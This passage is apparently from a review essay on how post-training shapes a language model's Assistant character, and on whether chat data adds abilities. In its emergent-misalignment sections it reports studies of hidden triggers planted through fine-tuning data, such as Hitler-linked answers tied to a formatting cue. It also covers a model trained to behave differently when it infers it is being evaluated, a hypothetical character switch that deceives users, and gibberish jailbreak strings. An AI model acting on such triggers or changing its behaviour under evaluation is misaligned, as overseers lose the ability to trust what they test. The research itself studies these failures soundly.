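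Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the character in GPT-4o's activations. They decomposed the activations into 2.1 million features, using a tool trained on pre-training text, and ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the harmful fine-tuning. Ten of the top thousand controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and could induce misalignment rates of up to 62% with a single feature. They searched a million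 pre-training documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that the features represent characters, though showing that the effect depends on such stories would require a model pre-trained without them.

A rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning wears away a chat model's safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* refers in its subtitle to fine-tuning that "erodes safety alignment". Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this explanation, since the models with the best initial scores lost the most. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

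Two results with harmless data are even harder to explain as erosion. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states, the number the country had in the late nineteenth century. Another dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The 90 questions all carried the same unusual formatting instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 trained on this set gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses when the question carried that instruction. None of the 90 answers is harmful by itself, and the only link between them and the result is the character who would give them all.

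Emergent misalignment is less reliable than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both of two training runs. Smaller models can show the effect with other data. Qwen3-32B showed none after insecure code but a rate of about 42% after bad medical advice, in results they cite from another group. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. So training can first give the Assistant a narrow bad habit and change the rest of the character only later, if at all. The test could have missed small early changes, but the timing suggests that both routes in the worked example are possible.

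Nearly all of these experiments start from a finished chat model. They show that a few thousand SFT examples can alter an existing Assistant, which is only indirect evidence about how the first chat data turns a base model into an Assistant. Schreiber and Goldstein also included some base models, and two of them (DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base) became misaligned in one of two runs.

### When the user asks for the insecure code

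The worked example implies that training on the same insecure code should do little harm if the user requests it. Betley and colleagues tested this by keeping the responses but rewriting the requests so that users wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The broad misalignment disappeared from their tests. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play.

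Tan, Woodruff and colleagues turned the idea into a general technique in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They put a sentence such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when testing the model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The sentence has to describe the bad behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that mentioned only code did not.

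However, the technique also works for traits that have little to do with moral character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded each training example, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. A concurrent paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used examples that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training produced a model that was playful but hardly any briefer. Tan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than character selection: a prompt that makes the response less surprising lowers the loss on it, so training does little to change the model's general behaviour. This explanation is compatible with selecting a character but does not require it. The effect of rewording requests is therefore good evidence that what a model learns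 from a response depends on the request, but weaker evidence that the model is learning about a character.

Later tests found that much of the misalignment had become conditional on the prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues worded their test questions like the training requests, mentioning a class and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Without that wording the rate was near zero, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o's rate with the same wording was only 0.3%, so the result does not hold for every model. After training with the "malicious, evil" sentence, even an instruction such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring the behaviour back in GPT-4.1. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts do this best when their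 activations closely resemble those of the training prompt, and that similarity of activations predicts the effect better than similarity of wording.

Mixing in ordinary chat data has the same weakness, although it can appear to remove misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of each training set was general chat, only one of six small models showed significant misalignment, at 18%. *ContextLift* (2026) reduced misalignment rates from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6% by mixing in general examples. One sentence that pointed to the subject of the harmful data raised the rate again, to 19% for security, 42% for law and 58% for medicine.

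Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Few people or fictional characters are kind to everyone except people who fish, so it is hard to describe this training as having selected one character from pre-training. Dubiński and colleagues call the result "conditional personas". These are consistent with the update rule, which always takes the request into account, but they mean that predicting the Assistant's behaviour requires knowing which cues bring out which character, as well as knowing the Assistant's character.

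### Training on statements about an assistant

If a model's picture of the Assistant governs its behaviour, training it on statements about the Assistant should work as well as training it on examples of the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues cite two tests of this. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no demonstrations of this, yet the model responded in German when told to answer as Pangolin. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. After this training, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

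*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reverses the test. It trains models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including Pangolin and one that uses only words beginning with vowels. It reports that the models can use these descriptions to make inferences about samples of behaviour.

These results fit the view that the model learns facts about a character and then plays the character accordingly. They don't fit the idea that post-training only teaches a format, because a description of Pangolin contains no example of the format in which Pangolin replies. Developers can also put such descriptions into pre-training, though *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. The behaviours in the Pangolin and type-hint tests are easy to name and perform, so the tests don't show whether a description can instil something harder, like good judgement.

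### The Assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They instructed three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five different instructions. The researchers discarded responses that did not fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest, which gave them a point in activation space for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary manner. Then

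Assistant axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation over the roles.

Some such difference always exists, so the definition alone proves little. More interestingly, when the default Assistant is left out, the roles themselves vary most along a similar direction in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default Assistant lies near the evaluators' end, but is somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions of variation.

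Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers had Qwen play an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that made it. After they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Keeping activations within the Assistant's normal range cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no loss on four tests of ability. Conversations about emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved all three models away from the Assistant end without any attack. The axis measures closeness to the Assistant rather than goodness, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far along it, even though a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

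The axis already exists in base models, before post-training. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways. They fed the chat model's role-play responses to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found main directions nearly identical to the chat model's. They also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations then described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. In base models the axis seems to stand for helpful people, and post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

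However, each test relies on the chat model for either its text or its axis. Neither shows that a base model writing freely would arrange its characters along this axis, so Marks and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they write that the same axis exists in the pre-trained models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) avoids this problem by taking directions for character traits from early pre-training checkpoints of Olmo 3. These directions still steered the same traits after SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training did suppress the traits, but mostly during preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, rather than during SFT. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims support for the persona selection model because probes for emotion work equally well in base and chat models, though probes are weaker evidence than steering.

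### Behaviour that does not look like a character's

Marks and colleagues list several observations that seem to contradict their account. Chat models make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They also contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it at the start of its answer, and then apologised for the denial. Researchers have also used automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, although no character would find such strings persuasive.

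Marks and colleagues answer that the model is still simulating the Assistant in these cases, but doing it badly. A character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. An actor may give an incoherent performance because the stage directions are contradictory. The strings affect the author rather than the character, roughly as alcohol would. Each explanation is plausible, but together they make the account hard to refute, because any human-like behaviour counts as the character and any other behaviour can count as a fault in the simulation. Marks and colleagues do make one exception, for text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message that an author hides in the digits of the dialogue.

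They also accept that post-training creates some new internal features, which rules out the most extreme version of their view.

### Whether anything acts behind the character

Marks and colleagues frame the question of how complete this account is as one about how much of a system's agency belongs to the Assistant. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future and acting on them after reasoning about consequences. If all of the agency belongs to the Assistant, making the system safe comes down to giving the Assistant good intentions, but that is not enough if some of the agency lies elsewhere.

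In the operating-system view, the model is a neutral simulator and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. The simulator has no goals, just as the laws of physics have none. In the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, which has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that post-training produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users although neither character lies. The fish recipes suggest that training can produce switches of this general kind, but not that a switch has goals.

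Two considerations favour the first reading. First, reusing characters from pre-training is an easy way for a network to fit post-training data, which consists almost entirely of dialogue that a helpful person could have written. Second, chat models behave much like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as a line in a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A hidden agent behind the character would presumably have shown some consistent purpose there.

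A coin-flip test provides evidence on the other side. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered two tasks, a dice calculation if a coin came up heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails, and ended the text just before the result. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message instead of replying to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each about 50%. Post-training had thus given the model a preference that affects text outside the Assistant's lines. Defenders of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits spread to other characters, while defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself has acquired the preference. Marks and colleagues concede that their observations do little to decide between these readings. They also expect that longer post-training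 could make the account less accurate, since networks trained by reinforcement learning alone have reached superhuman level at chess and Go with no characters to draw on.

### Criticism from outside, and what would refute the account

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training damages a model's ability to play characters, as well as selecting a different one. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing 100 different personas. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised the share of its answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent in all four of the large models they tested. If training had only replaced the Assistant with a villain, the models should still have played other personas as well as before.

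Costa and Vicente's control, training on secure code, weakens their result somewhat. It also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, and cut the measure of consistency by 60% across the four models, compared with 75% for insecure code. Much of the damage therefore comes from narrow fine-tuning of any kind. But the models' scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, so they had not simply become less capable. Costa and Vicente accept that selection and damage can happen together.

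*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice cluster together, far from insecure code, which suggests that the effects depend on the dataset. This counts against the idea that a single "evil" persona is behind every case, but it would not contradict the persona selection model, which allows for many kinds of bad character.

A fair test of the account would fix its predictions in advance. One of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained nothing worse than unpopular taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it still produced some emergent misalignment. In hindsight, one can say that such answers suggest a contrarian and that contrarians say shocking things, but hardly anyone would have predicted the result. In a fair test, people would read each dataset before training and judge what sort of person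 would write the responses. The account would fail if datasets that suggest a decent writer produced misalignment as often as those that suggest a malicious one. The separate claim that the character explains everything would be false if a model pursued the same goal in chat, in computer code and in plain text with no Assistant in it, and no character in its training data would have that goal.

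## The view that chat data teaches new abilities, and how the addition is measured

According to both the superficial alignment hypothesis and the persona selection model, most of what a chat model can do comes from pre-training. But on tasks with right and wrong answers, scores can keep rising long after a model has learned the format. Whether the model has gained an ability depends on what counts as adding one, and researchers have proposed two quite different ways to measure this.

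### Scores that keep rising

The most direct case comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They took base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and fine-tuned separate copies on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of one task, as far as each dataset's size allowed. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K, with 7,500 training examples), multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts (2,700), programming (10,000) and instruction following. For instruction following, they used 5,000 requests with many explicit constraints from Conifer and, as a separate training set, 15,000 plainer requests from Dolly. They tested these models on IFEval, whose requests include rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. All the training was SFT, with three passes over the data.

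On every task, the scores roughly followed a power law,

P = a × D^(1/b),

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/b), so a smaller b means that extra data helps more. These are the constants for Llama-3-8B, with the scores they imply:

| Task | a | b | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 | Relative gain |
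|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| Multi-hop questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12% |
| Programming | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |

The mathematics curve keeps climbing after a thousand examples, reaching 62% at the full 7,500. If a thousand were enough to bring out everything the model had, the curve would be flat beyond that point. The gains in programming are too small to count much against the hypothesis.

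The formula works only over a limited range. It wrongly gives a score of zero for a model with no fine-tuning, and it puts Llama-3-8B above 100% in mathematics at about 280,000 examples. It also fits the results for multi-hop questions loosely. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 28%, but the model scored 36% on a test of only 100 questions.

The same curves show how much a model's score depends on pre-training. With all 7,500 mathematics examples, the fitted scores are 62% for Llama-3-8B, 49% for Mistral-7B and 22% for Llama-2-7B. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the curves of different models did not cross, so a base model that started ahead on a task stayed ahead.

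They then compared task-specific data with LIMA's 1,000 general examples. Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. On multi-hop questions, it scored 21% with LIMA and 36% with task-specific data. However, when GPT-4o judged the responses to each GSM8K problem, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens the preference-based evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

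### Format errors and reasoning errors

Format could still explain part of the gap between 14.7% and 46.5%. The mathematics examples split each problem into smaller questions, answer them in turn and give the result after a fixed marker. A model that learns this layout may get more answers right simply because it writes out the steps.

To separate improvements in format from improvements in reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o check wrong answers separately for errors in format, reasoning and, in mathematics, calculation. The answers came from the base model and from copies trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the training set grew. Mathematics scores also rose with more training data on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, so the gains were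 not simply due to the models having seen the GSM8K test questions during pre-training.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 in multi-hop questions) than with format errors (0.93 and 0.83). This adds little evidence, because they compared only four versions of the model and reasoning errors are usually what makes an answer wrong. The continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence. However, Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had, and error counts can't rule that out.

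### Using information from after pre-training

For their other experiment, they collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One was directly about the fact, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father.

They gave the events to two models, the Llama-3-8B base model and a copy they had first trained on multi-hop questions that contained no news. In one condition, they fine-tuned the models on the direct questions and answers. In another, they left the weights unchanged and put the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

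| Source of the new information | Direct, base | Direct, multi-hop training | Two-step, base | Two-step, multi-hop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| Event in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that post-training for reasoning helps a model both learn new information and use it. Their results are stronger evidence for better use than for better learning. After fine-tuning on news events, the model with multi-hop training scored 18 points higher than the base model on two-step questions, but it had already scored 15 points higher before that fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the events raised its score by 28 points and the base model's by 25, a difference too small to be meaningful on 100 questions.

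With the event in the prompt, the model with multi-hop training gained 44 points and the base model gained 22. Some of the difference comes from learning to answer questions at all. On two-step questions with the event in the prompt, the base model scored 34%, a base model first trained on LIMA scored 48%, and the model with multi-hop training scored 71%. So general chat data accounts for 14 of the 37 points between the lowest and highest scores, and the other 23 depended on practice at combining facts. This is probably the study's best evidence that SFT can teach more than a conversational format.

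### What new facts do to old ones

The base model's 65% on direct questions shows that SFT can also teach facts, although the test reused questions from the training set. Researchers have long suspected that training a model to state things it doesn't know may also teach it to make things up.

Testing this requires knowing what the model knew beforehand. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, with two grades in between. About 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question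 sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions of the same kinds.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, accuracy fell. A simple linear formula describes the results well:

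accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples).

In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown examples should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. In a run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not appear in training, with a smaller coefficient of −3.0. After 50 passes over only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the best point of the same run.

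Developers can avoid most of this by stopping early or by removing the unknown examples, which did not lower accuracy in these tests. They can also replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model answered only 56–59% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it.

These results support the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis that concerns knowledge. But Gekhman and colleagues think fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of known facts also matters. A model trained on facts it had recalled with some prompts but not others correctly answered 69.9% of test questions about such facts, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on highly known facts. Every example had the same format, so the difference must come from how well the model learned to use what it already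 knew.

They tested a single model, but later studies found the same effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the new facts were removed from the training set, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect with open-domain instruction data, which is closer to real chat data than a list of short questions.

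Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gained tighter control by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further pre-training. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. When they replaced all the examples of one kind, such as birth years, with facts about people the model had never met, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half:

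| Kind of fact | All training facts known | This kind unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on real-world questions also fell, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. A small number of unknown facts did much more damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. The share of new facts in a whole dataset therefore predicts the risk poorly.

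The damage also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on a reasoning task about unknown people and then reworded the test questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions that used similar words to ask something different, but by only 6.7 on questions that asked the same thing in different words. They link the fall to attention, which lets the network draw on earlier tokens, because models trained on new facts attended less to the name in the question. Limiting how much the attention layers' outputs could change reduced the damage. However, on some tests attention to the names fell further under this limit, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

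The old facts do not seem to have disappeared. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, but made the last 20% of the training data known facts about people who were not in the test. The model was then nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts evenly through the training worked less well. A model that had lost the old facts could not have recovered them from examples about other people, although *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* calls the effect "factual forgetting".

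### Measuring by depth: changing only the last layer

Facts are therefore weak evidence that chat data adds a great deal, because models learn them slowly and with drawbacks. Skills such as mathematics are better evidence, though it is harder to tell what a model could already do. One approach is to define superficial changes by where they occur in the network and measure how much of a chat model's improvement they can reproduce.

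*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* does this with the last layer, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. If h is the final activation and W the matrix of weights in the last layer, then

token scores = W × h.

The researchers froze everything that computes h in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and added a trainable correction, ΔW, so that the scores became (W + ΔW) × h. They trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the official chat model. ΔW can change which words the model chooses, but not how the earlier layers process the text. The researchers call what ΔW captures superficial knowledge, and the rest of the chat model's advantage deeper knowledge.

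| Test | 7B base | 7B, last layer changed | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, last layer changed | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful responses | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| ToxiGen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

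The last layer alone recovers all of the gain on the safety and toxicity tests, an average of 58% of the gain in mathematics and, by the researchers' figures, 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The chat models had been through preference training as well as SFT, so these percentages cover all of post-training.

One GSM8K problem, which asks for the total cost of several dozen pastries, shows the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it began "To find the total cost", correctly worked out costs of $204, $160 and $330, and then wrongly added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. The new layer supplied the step-by-step layout, which helped a great deal, but it did not make the addition reliable.

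The safety result is striking, but AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score 0%. The researchers also trained ΔW on questions from the same four collections they used for testing, which may have made the task easier. Still, the same base models gave harmful responses 84% and 82% of the time after fine-tuning on LIMA, so not every kind of chat training lowers the rate this far.

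A related correction, applied to token scores instead of the final activation, could also repair a chat model. A small amount of further fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%, and adding the correction lowered it to 8%. Much of what makes this model decline harmful requests thus appears to be a change in how it begins its responses. The base and chat models again differed most in about the first ten tokens, and the new last layer removed nearly all of that difference.

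It is debatable whether the last layer is the right place to draw the line. In Llama-2-7B that layer contains about 131 million weights, so a change there may be shallow but still large. By contrast, a prompt of a few hundred words can affect the activations in every layer.

### Measuring by length: task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the size of the addition instead of its depth. They ask how much information one must supply to get a given score, with and without the model. A task consists of a range of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of task T at score d is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that achieves at least that score:

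C(T at score d) = length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T.

The program has to contain everything it needs. To solve school mathematics problems, it would have to include enough English to read them. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights without counting them towards its length:

C(T at score d | model) = length of the shortest such program with access to the model.

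The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

I = C(T at score d) − C(T at score d | model).

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many complex and useful tasks, a short program can achieve a high score if it uses a pre-trained model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program had to be 10 gigabytes long to reach that score without the model, but only 1 megabyte long with it. The model would then contain 9.999 gigabytes of the information needed.

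They build such programs in three ways, which correspond to the three usual arguments for the hypothesis.

- Compressed data. The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself helps to compress the examples, since text that it finds probable takes fewer bits to store. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the pre-training loss in different units.
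- Small weight changes. The program contains numbers to add to the model's weights. A method called LoRA builds the change to a large matrix from two narrow ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the smallest such change needs 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.
- Prompts. The program contains a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes a description of the task, and leaves the weights alone.

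Each of these gives only an upper bound on the complexity. If a 100-kilobyte program reaches the target score, the shortest program that does so can't be longer than that, but a 10-kilobyte one may exist. No general procedure can find the shortest program, which is also true for Kolmogorov complexity, the older measure from which this one derives. The lengths also leave out the code of standard Python libraries, which all the programs can use.

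### How short the programs are

The experiments used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The checkpoints came from the end of the first stage of training, so Olmo 3 had not yet been trained on the instruction-style text in its mid-training data.

Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Well over half of that program is the script that runs the model, so very little of it can be about mathematics. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

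Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed data among those of medium length, and weight changes among the longest. The results showing that a good prompt, a few examples or a few parameters can turn a base model into an assistant are therefore points on a single curve of score against program length.

Base models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes in mathematics and 3 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete copy of its weights. The true minimum for SmolLM3 is probably far lower, because the mathematics training set compresses to about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle produce the same weights.

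After post-training, longer programs made hardly any difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough for strong performance, although in their detailed results the curves flatten at around 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Either way, the length needed falls by a factor of several hundred or more. As a partial explanation, they acknowledge that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval.

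### Why both sides can accept the numbers

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and showed that they often don't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the claim has to specify a target score. If a few hundred bytes are enough to reach 72%, that remains true even if reaching 90% takes far more. They also found that training only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. They therefore argue that when last-layer training fails to match full fine-tuning in mathematics, this does not show that the missing part is large.

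The two sides' measurements are compatible. A power law in the number of examples describes much the same thing as a curve of score against program length, since more examples make a longer program. Supporters of the hypothesis can point out that a few megabytes is tiny beside the 24 terabytes of uncompressed text in Olmo 3 7B's pre-training, while critics can point out that those megabytes raise the score by tens of percentage points. On this account, pre-training makes an ability reachable, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

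For a user this difference is large. A typed request is a very short program, perhaps a few hundred bits when compressed. If a model needs a 625-kilobyte program to do mathematics well, it will do mathematics badly when given only such a request. After post-training, the same request is enough. This change could be called a new ability or easier access to an old one, and the measurements are consistent with both descriptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis is clearer than the original, but it is hard to refute because they decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial.

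Easier access does not account for the whole gain. The best mathematics score obtained from SmolLM3's pre-trained checkpoint was 58.4%, whereas the post-trained model reached 82.8%. Some unknown program might close this gap. Part of the gap may also come from mid-training, which took place between the two checkpoints and used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion for post-training.

A short program also does not prove that the ability was already in the model, because a program's length does not reflect how long it has to run. The rules of chess and the code for a network to learn by playing against itself would fit into a fairly short program, yet running it for long enough could turn a network with no chess ability into a strong player. The definition of I would give the pre-trained model no credit in this case, because the program would be about as short without it. But applying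 that definition requires C(T), the length needed without any model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say is too difficult to estimate. They therefore measure only how little has to be added to a pre-trained model, and assume that the tasks would be complex without one. This assumption is reasonable for translation and word problems, which require a command of ordinary language. It is less secure for skills that a model could acquire through long practice against an automatic check, as in reinforcement learning.

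## The view that assistant behaviour can be taught during pre-training

Pre-training and SFT use almost the same loss, so a developer can put an example of good behaviour into either corpus. Some researchers conclude that the two kinds of data differ partly in when the model sees them. On this view, developers could teach a model during pre-training what it usually learns from chat data, and the lessons might last longer.

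### How far the line has already blurred

Some developers already mix instruction data into pre-training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" when pre-training Alibaba's Qwen2 models to improve instruction following, as they had for earlier Qwen models, but they do not say how much. They also used Qwen models to filter the corpus and write part of it, without specifying whether these were base or chat models. For the next generation, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the chat model Qwen2-Instruct scored the training samples and sorted them by subject. Such a filter probably favours text that resembles a chat model's own answers, though the developers do not claim this. The Olmo 3 developers, by contrast, held their instruction-style text back until mid-training.

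Other developers remove text from the pre-training data for safety reasons. Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 says the team filtered the data to reduce the risk of unsafe output. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal information and sexual or other "not safe for work" content. It leaves filters for particular kinds of harm to future work. Filtering gives a model no examples of how to behave, but it does change which characters and answers appear in its training data.

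Chatbot output on the web is the hardest part to document, because it is usually unlabelled and so hard to count. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted its answers on forums and blogs, and later web crawls will have collected some of them. A base model that writes like an assistant may have learned to do so from these pages, from instruction data its developers added, or from older question-and-answer sites.

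### Changing only what a model reads about AI

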